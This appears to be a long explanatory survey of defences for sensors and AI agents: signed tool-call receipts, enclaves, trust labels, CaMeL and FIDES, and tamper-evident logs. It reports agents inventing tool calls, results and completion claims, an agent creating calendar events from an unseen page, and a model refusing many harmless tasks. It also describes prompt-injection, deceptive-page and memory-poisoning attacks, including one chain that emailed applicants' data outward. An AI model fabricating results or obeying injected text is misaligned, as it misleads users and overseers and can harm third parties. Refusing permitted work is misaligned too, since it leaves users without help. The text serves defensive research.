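Some attacks leave traces in the signal. A very strong light or sound can push a component to its maximum output, which a circuit can detect. A drone can carry a microphone to listen for sounds that would shake its gyroscope. Active sensors such as lidars can use a form of challenge-response test, varying their pulses at random and rejecting echoes that do not match.

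Yan and colleagues point out that detecting a false signal does not recover the correct reading. A car on a motorway must still respond when its lidar may be wrong, and if it stops at every alarm, an attacker can stop it by setting one off. Designers therefore also try to keep false signals out, for instance by narrowing the lidar's field of view, shielding wires, improving filters, or sampling at irregular intervals so that a fast vibration no longer looks like a steady movement.

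Plausibility limits compare a reading with what is physically possible. A ship cannot move 50 kilometers in a second, and a receiver's clock should not jump by several milliseconds. But a limit has to allow for normal movement and error, so it catches sudden changes much better than gradual ones. An error that grows by one meter per second would look harmless from one second to the next but reach 3.6 kilometers after an hour. Plausibility limits also cannot expose a false reading that describes an ordinary situation, such as an empty road.

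### When sensor fusion fails

Sensor fusion combines several measurements of the same thing, so that an attacker has to falsify more than one. Whether this works depends on how the system combines them. Suppose a vehicle estimates its position along a road in three ways and gets 0, 0 and 300 meters because an attacker has spoofed one of them. The average is 100 meters, which is wrong, but the median is 0, which is correct. If the attacker shifts two of the three to 300, the median is also 300, and the one correct sensor looks faulty.

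Sensor fusion depends on sensors that do not fail together. Some receivers compare Galileo signals on two frequency bands, but the attack in *Practical Spoofing Attacks* includes forging consistent signals on both. The two bands are therefore not independent sources when an attacker controls the radio environment.

Some aircraft instruments share an input. IATA notes that terrain warnings, position broadcasts and some digital messages to air traffic control all use satellite position or time. If the satellite position is false, the terrain display and the position broadcast may agree with each other and both be wrong, so a pilot cannot verify one by comparing it with the other.

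In the CHAI experiments, the robotic vehicle's model recognized the obstacle but followed the sign anyway. Adding a lidar would help little if a sign could override its readings as easily. A safer design would have a simpler program stop the vehicle whenever something is in its path, regardless of how the model interprets a sign. Burbano and colleagues similarly argue that a robot must judge whether an instruction is appropriate to its physical situation and its mission.

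For aircraft, IATA recommends comparing the satellite position with ground-based radio beacons, inertial instruments that measure the aircraft's own motion, visual landmarks and air traffic control. These checks are useful because a false satellite signal does not affect ground beacons or landmarks. But they cost money to maintain, and satellite navigation makes the beacons seem redundant on most days. In the 2026 IATA presentation *Safe Flight Operations in a more fragmented and conflicted world*, Careen urges governments to keep the beacons until robust alternatives are in place.

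## Signed receipts for an AI agent's tool calls

Pilots can check a doubtful position against what they see from the window. An AI agent that works on a computer learns about the outside world only through its tools, which are programs such as a mailbox search or a web browser. At its center is a language model, which reads text and often images, and writes text. The model cannot open a mailbox itself, so another program, called the runtime or harness, acts for it:

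1. The runtime gives the model the user's request and a list of available tools.
2. The model writes a tool call in an agreed format, with the name of a tool and the inputs for it, called arguments.
3. The runtime recognizes the call, carries it out and receives data from the tool.
4. The runtime adds the returned text or images to what the model reads next. The model then requests another call or writes its answer.

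The user often sees only the answer. The model generates that answer as text, just as it generates a tool call, and nothing forces the answer to agree with the data from step 3. A model can also write out a call that the runtime never performs, followed by a result that no tool returned.

### Invented calls and results

In April 2025, the research group Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often described actions it had not taken. For example, it claimed to have run Python code, although it had no tool for running code. When users questioned the claim, it defended it with more invented details, in one case a laptop on which it said it had run the program.

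The problem persists in later systems. *AgentAM* (November 2026) describes an agent that helps choose settings for a metal 3D printer by consulting a prediction model. In 725 runs with its tools disconnected, the agent never told the user that it could not reach them. In 80.4% of the runs, it wrote a fake tool call. In 17.5%, it also made up a result and reported it as the prediction model's output, such as a "spatter index of 1.41" with a confidence interval.

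With a more neutral prompt, the fake calls disappeared but most of the invented numbers remained. Of the answers to 505 requests for the prediction model's output, 90% still contained predictions, verdicts on defects or recommended settings. A filter that looked for telltale formatting blocked only 12% of the answers given under this prompt. Well-written inventions are hard to detect with software that examines only an answer's wording.

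The runtime is sometimes partly responsible for made-up tool results. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, examined 13 older models and found that they reported results from tool calls that never ran in 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. The runtime in these tests accepted a tool call and a final answer in the same output. If a model wrote both, the run ended before the runtime could carry out the call, and the user received the model's guess. A stricter runtime would presumably have prevented many of these cases.

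A model can also misreport a call that did take place. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values that only a tool could supply, such as an account balance, and made every call return something unusable. In 14.1% of 688 cases, the model gave an invented or unusable value as the answer or made up a reason for refusing. The rate was zero when the tool reported an error, but 45.3% when the tool reported success and returned a redaction mark in place of the value.

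Adding one instruction to state, before answering, whether the retrieval had worked cut the overall rate to 0.87%. Sethi and colleagues used simulated tools and mainly one model, which is now old, so the rates may not carry over to current agents. The instruction takes almost no effort to add and seems worthwhile, but the resulting statement is still the model's own account of what happened.

Developers of newer models track the problem too. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in its safety documents for the Claude 5 models, and OpenAI lists overclaimed success among misaligned behaviors in its document for GPT-5.6. A common remedy is to have a second model read the record of a run, but *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that AI judges tend to reward the behavior that accompanies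 a false report of success. On one set of everyday app tasks, false reports of success made up 75.8% of failures among agents that explicitly announce when they have finished.

Trusted-sensor laundering can also start with an agent that invents an observation and writes it into a genuine record. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent booking a trip in a browser. It skipped the snapshot it needed to see the page, said it could see the reservation details, and then created two real Google Calendar events with flight numbers and a "confirmed" status. If a second agent later read the calendar, the tool would work correctly and a signed receipt would accurately record the flights it returned.

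### The fields of a receipt

A tool receipt is a signed record that an agent's tool was called with certain inputs and returned certain data. Gupta (2025), in *Verifiability-First Agents*, defines one with six fields:

R = (id, tool, H(a), H(r), t, σ)

Here a stands for the arguments, r for the data that came back, H for a hash function and t for the time of the call. The last field is the signature over the other five:

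σ = Sign(SK, id ‖ tool ‖ H(a) ‖ H(r) ‖ t)

The id is unique, so an answer can refer to one particular call. The two hashes identify the exact arguments and result without storing them, so a log of receipts need not contain anyone's mail. Somebody has to keep the originals, though, because a hash can confirm a result but not reproduce it.

The signature is useful only if the model cannot reach the private key SK. Otherwise, an agent that can read files and run programs could find the key and sign results it made up. In Gupta's design, a wrapper sits between the model and its tools. It hashes the arguments, forwards the call, hashes the result, and sends everything to a separate local service that holds the key. The service refuses any call that tries to bypass the wrapper.

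A program cannot check a sentence such as "I found three emails" from hashes alone, because a hash does not show how many emails there were. A receipt system published in March 2026 therefore also records the number of results and a few key facts from them. It authenticates receipts with an HMAC, a hash that depends on a secret key. Unlike an ordinary signature, an HMAC is made and checked with the same key, so anyone who can check a receipt can also forge one. That is acceptable inside a single company's system, but the receipts give outsiders no independent evidence. Gupta's service uses RSA signatures, which anyone with the public key can check.

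### Three emails and an empty result

Suppose a user asks an agent whether Alice has written about a contract. The model requests a mailbox search, the mailbox returns an empty list, and the runtime issues a receipt with a result count of 0. The model nevertheless answers that it found three emails from Alice, and cites the receipt. A checking program then works as follows:

1. It looks up the receipt's id. If no such receipt exists, the model invented the call.
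2. It recomputes the HMAC with the secret key. A match shows that the runtime issued the receipt and that nobody has changed it.
3. It compares the number in the answer, 3, with the count in the receipt, 0. They differ, so the program blocks the answer or warns the user.

Comparing a claim with the recorded facts is trivial, but it is harder to establish which sentences in an answer are claims about which calls. The March 2026 system prompts the model to label each statement with a category such as tool output, inference or outside testimony. Claude models did so 92% of the time and open models 85%, and the system treats statements without a proper label as unsupported. A model could also label an inference as tool output, and the program would have to detect this by comparing the statement with the recorded facts.

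A correct check can still leave the user misinformed. If Alice had written from a new address, the search would have returned nothing, and the false answer "Alice has not written" would match the receipt.

### Detection rates and costs

The system's developers tested it on 1,800 scenarios in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish, in which they had planted six types of error. It caught 91% of the errors and raised false alarms in 4% of the clean scenarios. It did best on invented tool calls, catching 94.2%, and caught 87.6% of wrong counts like the one in the email example. Looking up an id should catch every invented call, so the program presumably missed some because it did not recognize that a sentence referred to a call. The system did worst on invented web sources, catching 78.4%, because it has to fetch the page again, and the page may have changed or be unavailable.

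The check added about 12 milliseconds to each answer, and fetching sources again added another 200 to 500. Asking the model the same question twice and comparing its answers took three to five seconds longer and caught only 45% of the errors. A zero-knowledge proof would take about three minutes per question and would show that a particular model computed the answer correctly, which can be true even when the model made the answer up.

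These rates come from planted errors, and real ones may be subtler. Of the statements the system rated as fully verified, 98.7% were true. Most of the rest had valid receipts for wrong data that the tool had returned. If an agent's tools returned wrong data more often, as they might when reading the open web, a larger share of its fully verified statements would be false, and their receipts would still be valid.

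Gupta's results are harder to interpret because some of the paper's figures conflict. In 150 test runs with small models, a system that combined receipts with automated auditors detected rule violations in 11.9 seconds on average, compared with 21.8 seconds for ordinary log monitoring. That is a reduction of about 45%, but the text gives it as 12.4%. The false alarm rate is below 7% in the text but 9% in the results table. The claim that receipts slow an agent by less than 6.5% is plausible because a signature needs little computation.

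### Signing by the runtime

Keeping the signing key in the runtime, or in a service beside it as in Gupta's design, protects the user from a model that reports calls it never made, because the model cannot produce valid receipts for them. The receipts also protect against later edits to the log by anyone without the key.

Signed receipts do not protect against the operator, the company or person who runs the agent. The operator controls the runtime and can have it sign invented results without help from anyone else. This matters if the operator sells the agent's work to a client or has to prove to a regulator what the agent did, but it matters little to a business that runs its own agent and only wants to catch the agent's mistakes.

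### Signing inside an attested enclave

The operator can instead put the runtime and its key in an enclave, a sealed-off area of the processor like the one where Vronicle ran its video filters. Attestation then shows a client which program holds the key. If the operator swaps in a program that signs invented results, a client who checks the attestation will see that it has changed. The client still needs a reason to trust the approved program, because Husain and Nguyen's experiment with photographs showed that an approved program can do secret work and still pass every check.

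If the enclave opens the encrypted connection to the mail service itself, the operator cannot change the reply on the way. But if ordinary software fetches the reply and passes it in, the enclave signs whatever it receives. Changing the reply before it reaches the enclave would be an injection attack, like feeding false pixels to a camera's signing chip. The operator can also run the agent ten times and show the client only the receipts from the run it prefers.

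The enclave fails if its manufacturer helps the operator, or if the operator obtains the keys. Physical attacks on enclaves have exposed attestation keys, which would let an attacker vouch for a program that never ran. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 mechanisms for governing AI systems in use. Ansari treats the company that deploys a model as a possible adversary that might subvert attestation or lie about which model it runs. Fifteen of the mechanisms build on technology already in commercial use, but Ansari rates none of them adequate against a highly capable state that deploys the model itself.

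### Signing by the service that receives the call

A protocol published in June 2026 keeps the signing key with the service that an agent calls, such as a mail service, bank or shop, rather than with the agent's operator. The service makes its own record of the call and signs this receipt with a key that no one else holds. It encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public append-only log, where anyone can detect a deleted or altered entry. The owner later finds the receipts using a hash of the authorization token that the agent presented. In tests on a laptop, the median time was 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt and 0.28 to check one, excluding the time to send it to a log.

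A receipt signed by the service protects the owner against both the agent and its operator, because neither has the service's key. In the access-control logic, a runtime's receipt has the form "K says (W says s)", where K is the runtime's key and W is the service. A receipt from the service is W's own statement, so the reader doesn't have to rely on anyone else's report of it.

The service can still lie, and if it colludes with the operator, the two can produce receipts for transactions that never took place. A transaction that involves several services is harder to fake because all of them would have to take part. The receipt also records only what the service sent, so it would still be correct if the operator altered the reply before the model read it.

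Missing receipts cause more trouble than forged ones. If an agent calls only services that do not sign receipts, the log records nothing, and the agent's owner cannot tell this from an agent that did nothing. A log's operator could also withhold ten of twenty matching receipts, and the ten it returned would still pass every check. When the protocol appeared, no service had adopted it. Services have little reason to do the extra work unless a regulator, a payment system or their customers demand it.

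Receipts from two signers can reveal more than either does alone. In one of Gurram's experiments, the runtime changed an argument after the model wrote its call, for instance replacing London with Manchester in a weather request. A receipt for the model's original call would contain a hash of the London request, and the weather service's receipt would contain a hash of the Manchester request. Both receipts would be accurate, and the mismatch would show where the error entered.

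### Audits of sealed agent traces

A dishonest or confused agent can attach a valid receipt to the wrong sentence, no matter who signs the receipts. For example, it might support "I found three emails from Alice" with the receipt for a different search that did return three results. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of substitution "transplantation", in which a citation and a trace (the record of the run) are each valid but do not belong together.

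Their system seals the trace by hashing every event in order, up to and including the answer. For each claim in the answer, it then computes a joint hash, which in simplified form is

D = H(E ‖ C ‖ P ‖ S ‖ M).

E is the hash of the events, C is a hash of the claim's exact wording, and P is the claim's position in the answer. S is a hash of the list of source passages, and M identifies the run and the version of the source material. Moving the claim to another run or swapping a source passage changes one of these five parts, so D no longer matches.

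Hu and colleagues tried 1,280 substitutions of valid parts across claims, runs and sources, and the system detected 1,275 of them. When they moved claims between answers, a citation with a separate trace detected 18% of the substitutions, adding a shared run number raised this to 23%, and the full system detected 99%. Most of this improvement came from the joint hash. The full system also rejected all 144 cases of cruder tampering, such as altered quotes and reordered events.

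None of this tests whether the passage supports the claim. The simplest support check in the study accepts a claim if at least half of its words appear in the passage. By that rule, "the bridge is safe" supports "the bridge is not safe". The researchers submitted 16 claims designed to exploit this weakness, and all 16 passed. On 384 pairs of claims and passages that human annotators had judged, the word-overlap rule accepted 32% of the unsupported claims, while a stricter rule that looks for contradictions accepted 7%.

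The receipts barely affected the agents' work. Agents completed 71.4% of their tasks without receipts and 71.1% with the simplest kind.

The design assumes that the logging program records events accurately. The system computes the seal after the answer, from the events the program recorded. If the program records a search that never ran, the seal will still be valid and will protect the false entry from later correction. Hu and colleagues state this assumption and leave compromised logging programs to future work.

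### Five claims behind one answer

An agent that tells its user "your mailbox contains three emails from Alice" implies five things: the tool call happened, it returned the data the agent is reporting, the data came from the claimed source, the data is true, and the model relied on it. A valid receipt may support only some of these claims.

| Claim | Runtime's receipt | Enclave's receipt | Receiving service's receipt |
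|---|---|---|---|
| The call happened | Yes, if the operator is honest | Yes, if the hardware and program are sound | Yes, if the service is honest |
| These bytes came back | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition | Only that the service sent them |
| This source sent them | Only on the operator's word | Yes, if the enclave made the secure connection itself | Yes |
| They are true | No | No | Only where the service is an authority on the matter |
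| The model relied on them | No | No | No |

The exception in the fourth row follows from the jurisdiction rule. A mail service has authority over which messages it holds, and a bank has authority over the balance it records, so an honest receipt from either can settle those questions. But the mail service has no authority over what Alice wrote in her emails, and a website that signs its pages has no authority over whether a bridge collapsed. An agent can accurately fetch a page that contains false information.

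A receipt can't settle the last claim because it records only what happened outside the model. Hu and colleagues' joint hash can show that the run had retrieved a passage before the model wrote its claim, but the model may have ignored the passage and answered from memory. If the model's memory agrees with the passage, the record is the same whichever one it used.

An experiment can provide some evidence that an agent relied on a tool's result. In Gurram's tests with altered arguments, the error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5% across 1,085 pairs of runs, which suggests that the models often used what the tools returned. The increase overstates the effect on the answers, because the scoring also counts a run as wrong if the agent never corrects the altered call, whatever its answer says. To test a single answer, somebody could change the tool's result and run the agent again, preferably several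 times because models vary from run to run, and see whether the answer changes. In Hu and colleagues' tests, repeating a run took 16.9 seconds, compared with about half a millisecond to verify a receipt.

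## When an agent's tool faithfully returns a false source

A company asks its AI agent to pay an $18,400 invoice from a timber supplier. The invoice gives no bank details, so the agent looks the supplier up in an online trade directory that any registered visitor can edit. The night before, a stranger replaced the supplier's account number with their own. The browsing tool fetches the page, the agent copies the number correctly, and the money goes to the stranger.

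The receipt for the tool call is valid because the agent did call the tool at the recorded time, and the hash matches the page that came back. The stranger hid no instructions in the page, so a filter for hidden instructions would find nothing. *Utility Under Attack* (2026), a study of false entries in agents' memories, describes the same difficulty. Screening for malicious payloads misses a plain false statement because it doesn't contain one.

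### The server and the author

When a program opens an encrypted connection to a website, the site's certificate shows that the program has reached a server belonging to whoever controls that web address, and the encryption stops anyone from changing the page on the way. Neither identifies who wrote the text. The directory's server sends text by its owner, its advertisers and every visitor who has edited an entry, all under the same certificate.

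In the access-control logic, this adds a layer to the record. Let K be the tool's key, W the directory, A the person who last edited the entry, and s the statement that the supplier's account has this number. The record is then

K says (W says (A says s)).

The company can conclude s only if K has authority over what W sent, W has authority over who wrote each entry, and A has authority over the supplier's account number. The receipt supports only the first of these. The directory may not check who its editors are, and the company doesn't know A. If the supplier had published the number on its own website, the server's owner would normally also be the author, unless somebody had broken into the site.

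### Web-session proofs and the oracle problem

The runtime's receipt is useful evidence only to people who trust the company that operates the runtime. Saving a copy of the encrypted session would not fix this, because the website's private key signs only part of the opening exchange. After that, the server and the runtime protect the data with shared keys, so the company could write a false page and encrypt it just as the server would have. HMAC receipts have the same weakness because they also rely on a shared key.

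Much of the work on this problem comes from the blockchain field. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that moves money when a condition is met, such as paying a farmer after a frost. Many computers run the contract and must all reach the same result. They might get different answers if each looked up the temperature, so the contract cannot look it up itself. It relies on a service called an oracle to supply the temperature, and it pays out based on whatever figure it receives. Developers call this dependence the oracle problem.

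Town Crier, a research system from 2016, runs the oracle's program inside an Intel enclave. The enclave connects to the website, checks its certificate, extracts the requested value and signs it. Attestation shows which program holds the signing key.

DECO, published in 2020, needs no special hardware. The person who wants to prove something, called the prover, acts as the web client together with a verifier, and each holds only a share of the key that authenticates the data. The verifier reveals its share only after the prover has committed to the data received, so the prover cannot forge a reply. A zero-knowledge proof can then show, for example, that a bank balance exceeds a certain amount without revealing the balance. TLSNotary, an open-source project, also splits the client's role between two parties. Its verifier can act as a notary and sign the result for others to check later. The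 website need not cooperate with any of these systems.

| System | Who takes part | What the proof shows | What a reader must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town Crier | Website, enclave operator, smart contract | The website sent this value to the approved program | Intel's hardware, the program and the website |
| DECO | Website, prover, verifier | The website sent data with a stated property | The website, and the verifier if others rely on the result |
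| TLSNotary | Website, prover, notary | The website sent the parts of the page that the prover discloses | The website, and the notary not to collude with the prover |

A TLSNotary proof of the directory page would help the company in a dispute, because it could show an insurer that the directory displayed the stranger's number, but it would not have prevented the loss of the payment. The frost contract has the same limit, since it would pay out on an authentic weather station report even if somebody had chilled the station's thermometer.

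### Tool text read as instructions

The stranger could also have written instructions into the directory entry. A language model receives the user's request and the text from its tools as one sequence, and it has to work out from context which parts are commands. Training makes models better at this but does not guarantee that they get it right. In indirect prompt injection, the model follows a stranger's text as if it came from the user, much as the robots in the CHAI experiments followed printed signs.

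In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues measured this in October 2026 with 949 simulated attacks per model on office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. With no added defense, the attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and 0% against GPT-5.5.

The newer models have clearly improved, but the researchers warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, because the benchmark does not include attackers who adapt. Fable 5's low rate may partly reflect general caution, since it also refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. The attackers could see the whole conversation and succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%.

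### Screenshots taken as the state of the computer

Some agents operate a computer by looking at screenshots and choosing where to click. A screenshot accurately records the pixels on display, but a web page can draw almost anything inside its own window. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, placed fake cookie notices inside advertisements, so that an agent trying to dismiss the notice went to another website. The photographed television misleads a picture desk in the same way. *Visual Confused Deputy* (2026) defines the general failure as an agent approving an action that it would have refused if its perception of the screen had matched the computer's true state.

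In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026), Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues tested in October 2026 an ordinary computer-use agent running on UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open model. Manipulated pages led it to the harmful outcome in 67 of 74 cases (90.5%).

Stronger models also fall for deceptive pages. *Before Acting, Change the State* (Yang, Cheng and Xie, September 2026) tested an agent running GPT-5.6-Luna on websites with manipulative designs, such as a shop that adds a warranty to the basket unasked. On one set of sites, the agent reached an unwanted outcome in 29.5% of tasks when a site used one such trick and 54.4% when it used several. On a separate set of shopping tasks, the rate was 37.5%. Some of these failures may be oversights rather than misperceptions, since a careful reader could have noticed the warranty.

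Yang and colleagues also built a defense that predicts what an action would do on the current page and, before the agent acts, undoes anything the user did not ask for. It cut the rate on the shopping tasks to 0.3%, but task completion fell from 47.6% to 41.0%.

### A stranger's words in the agent's own notes

Many agents keep notes between sessions. Suppose the agent reads the directory in March and writes in its memory, in its own words, that the supplier uses a certain bank account. When it pays an invoice in May, the note appears to be its own earlier conclusion, and nothing in it shows that the account details came from a page anyone could edit.

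*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes this route and two related ones. In one, a trusted tool repeats untrusted text fed into it; in the other, an attacker plants several copies of a claim so that they seem to confirm one another. Tests published in June 2026 covered eight models, including GPT-5 Chat, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Undefended agents carried out the attacker's action in 68% of runs, averaged over the three routes.

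Laundering helped false memories get past defenses. It did not make them more persuasive, since the same agents acted on 84% of false memories that had not been laundered. A defense that scored how trustworthy each memory looked stopped every direct attack but none of the laundered ones, which still succeeded 68% of the time. The models are now old, and current ones may act on false memories less often.

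### Labels that travel with the data

A trust label stays with text when a program copies, summarizes or combines it, whereas a filter is meant to detect bad text. Under the basic rule for labels, Biba's low-water mark, a result can be no more trusted than its least trusted input. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) applies this rule to memory by scoring each note's origin and content separately and using the lower score, so confident wording cannot raise a note's trust above that of its source.

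Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, offer a more detailed version, in which the label is the set of people who could have written the data. If a payment order z combines an invoice x with a directory entry y, then

writers(z) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y).

Although only the supplier could have written the invoice, any visitor could have written the entry and so may have influenced the payment order.

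The rule severely limits what an agent can do when it applies to a whole conversation. Once the agent reads one email from outside, everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted, and it is no longer allowed to send a message or make a payment. In tests by Costa and colleagues, an ordinary agent using GPT-4o completed 98.8% of banking tasks without label checks and 37.5% with them.

A gentler option is to use trust only for ranking, so that a search of the agent's memory favors trusted entries. *Utility Under Attack* found no workable setting for this. A penalty strong enough to resist an attacker took 0.245 points from each untrusted entry, which could earn at most 0.45 for similarity to the question. Untrusted entries then hardly ever appeared in the results, though many were true and useful.

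### CaMeL: a plan made before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, divides the agent's work between two language models and an ordinary program:

1. A planning model reads only the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program, here to fetch the directory entry, extract the account number and pay the invoice.
2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted page and extracts the number.
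3. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks security policies before each tool call.

The planning model never receives the page, so instructions hidden there cannot add a second payment to the plan. But the stranger's account number still goes into the payment that was already planned. The only way to prevent this is for someone to write a policy that restricts where account numbers may come from.

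When Peters-Gill and colleagues gave every agent in their tests CaMeL without any such policies, the average success rate of injections across five models fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. But on a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Many tasks failed because the agent learned something partway through that its plan had not allowed for. In several runs, a tool could not find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones, and the remaining steps of the plan were run with the wrong data.

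The interpreter can also fail to propagate a label. If a program sets a value based on whether an untrusted page contains a certain word, the page has influenced the value, but CaMeL may still mark the value as trusted.

Planning without looking is even harder when an agent works on a computer screen. Foerster and colleagues' plans for such tasks averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five and four for text-based tasks. Their agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. A deceptive page cannot add a branch to the plan, but it can determine which branch the agent takes. In tests by Zingrillo and colleagues, such attacks succeeded in 87.8% of cases, almost as often as against the ordinary agent.

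The researchers' own system, COBRA, limits in advance what each branch may do. It checks outgoing web requests instead of clicks, because the same click can open a preview or confirm a transfer. COBRA stopped all 199 attacks in their benchmark and kept 97% of normal task completion. On four benchmarks by other researchers, it blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attacks. COBRA does not establish whether the page's content was true.

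### FIDES: hiding untrusted text from the planner

FIDES, the system Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the model plan as it goes. When a tool returns something less trusted than the conversation so far, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool, or have an isolated model extract information from it, without reading the text. The conversation stays trusted, and the variable keeps its label as less trusted.

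The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents using GPT-4o completed when nobody attacked them.

| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no label checks | Ordinary agent, label checks | FIDES, label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovers some of the performance lost to the checks, but still completes only about half the tasks on average, compared with 84% for the unprotected agent. A stronger model, OpenAI's o1, used the variables better. Some failures are intended, such as those on several banking tasks that ask the agent to read a file and act on it, for instance by scheduling a payment, which is what the company wanted with its invoice.

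The researchers counted 152 successful attacks against the unprotected agent and none against FIDES with label checks. They excluded attacks that changed only the text of a result and not the agent's actions. They had also labeled as untrusted every data field that the benchmark's attacks used, and no real company would have a list of the fields attackers will use.

The zero is also weak evidence about the supplier case, because the policies in these tests did not check the arguments of tool calls. The decision to pay came from the user and was trusted, so the stranger's account number could have gone through as an argument. FIDES can enforce a stricter rule, such as requiring a message's recipient, but not its text, to come from a trusted source. A similar rule for account numbers would have blocked the payment.

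### Labels lost between agents

Labels protect data only if every program passes them on. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents running GPT-5.2, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send a coworker a summary of some job applications. One agent read the applications from a database, one coordinated the work, and one sent messages. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database.

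The first two agents kept to their plans. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. Its planning model read the planted instruction and added an email sending the applicants' details to an outside address. Each agent had followed CaMeL's rules, but the untrusted text became trusted when it passed from one agent to the next. The researchers call this "boundary laundering". Every attack that still succeeded in their larger test of CaMeL worked this way.

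The fix splits each request into two parts. One is the instruction, which the receiving agent's planning model reads. The other is data from tools, which travels with its labels and is hidden from that model. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains data from a tool. With this change, no attack succeeded, and the completion rate for maintenance tasks fell by a further 3.2 points on average.

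Louck's system does the same for memory. It records each note's origin when the agent writes it, and it treats a summary of untrusted text as untrusted however the agent words it. None of the 192 attack attempts on each route succeeded. Louck reports that a defense in the style of CaMeL and FIDES failed 68% of the time. But Louck built that version and had it assume that the memory was clean, so the figure does not measure either system. Louck's system does not stop a false memory from influencing an answer that leads to no action.

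### Epistemic Guard: text that nobody can sign

Epistemic Guard, released in November 2026, combines signed receipts with labels for memory. According to Maxwell (2026), it sorts data into seven categories by origin, only five of which have a signing key. The other two, the model's own prose and untrusted text from tools, cannot enter the agent's memory as fact because the memory accepts only signed entries. In the supplier's case, the system would sign a receipt for fetching the page but could not sign the account number as a verified fact.

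In tests, the memory accepted all 200 authorized entries and rejected all 100 unauthorized ones. Half of the rejected entries were model prose and half had forged keys. None was untrusted tool text, so the tests did not directly cover a case like the supplier's. Maxwell also acknowledges that if a server misreports what it did, its false reply gets a valid signature.

A separate component compares the agent's answers with its receipts. In 60 live runs, it caught 25 of 26 unsupported claims but also flagged 13 of 34 sound answers. Maxwell accepts these false alarms because each leads to only one retry, while a missed claim can corrupt later work.

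A claim from the web can still enter memory as an inference if enough independent sources support it, so Epistemic Guard tries to count copies of one article as a single source. It recognized every set of copies when about 15% of the wording was changed, 40% of the sets when about 30% was changed, and none when about 45% was changed. Three differently worded pages with the same false account number could therefore count as three independent sources.

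### Who raises the label

If trust labels could never rise, the company could not pay a new supplier, because the account number has to come from outside. When Louck removed the step that raises trust, the attacks still failed, but the share of tasks completed fell from 96% to 77%.

FIDES can assign more trust to a piece of data the less information it can carry. A policy may accept a yes-or-no answer taken from an untrusted page, because one bit can't hold hidden instructions. The answer can still be false, and if the question is whether the supplier's bank details have changed, a false "no" is enough to misdirect a payment.

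Louck's system raises trust when two independent trusted sources agree, such as the company's supplier register and a confirmation from the bank. Someone must decide which sources count as trusted and whether they are independent. If no two such sources agree, the system asks the user to approve the exact account and amount, and the approval works only once. COBRA likewise asks the user for a critical value when no authorized source can supply it.

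The value of this endorsement depends on what the user does next. Costa and colleagues warn that people who receive many such requests get tired and approve them without thinking. An employee can check the account by calling the supplier on a number already in the company's files. Comparing the digits with the trade directory doesn't verify the account, because they will match even if the directory is wrong.

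## Logs and sensors used to oversee AI

Suppose the company discovers in June that its $18,400 went to a stranger. An investigator wants to know which page the agent read, what it paid and what it told its user. The runtime's log is the obvious evidence, but the investigator must first establish that nobody has edited it since it was written. Signatures on individual entries are not enough, because whoever holds the key can sign an altered entry, and anyone with access to the storage can delete an entry without invalidating the others.

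An append-only log makes such changes detectable. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs of website certificates, where a site's owner can notice if somebody else has obtained a certificate for the site.

### A log with four entries

Say the runtime wrote four entries about the payment:

- e₁: the agent read the invoice.
- e₂: the agent fetched the directory page.
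- e₃: the agent paid $18,400.
- e₄: the agent told its user that it had paid.

The log hashes each entry, so that h₁ = H(e₁) and so on. It then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, until one hash remains:

h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂)

h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄)

R₄ = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄)

This structure is called a Merkle tree, and R₄ is its root. Changing the amount in e₃ would change h₃, h₃₄ and R₄. The log's operator signs and publishes the root, which is the same length however many entries the log has.

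An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the tree. To prove that e₃ is there, the operator hands over the entry with two hashes, h₄ and h₁₂, and the investigator does the rest:

1. Hash e₃ to get h₃.
2. Hash h₃ together with h₄ to get h₃₄.
3. Hash h₁₂ together with h₃₄, and compare the result with the published root R₄.

The investigator doesn't need the text of the other three entries. Each level of the tree adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log with a million entries has only about 20 hashes.

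A consistency proof shows that a later tree contains everything in an earlier one, in the same order. Suppose the investigator had saved the root when the log held only three entries, which was

R₃ = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃).

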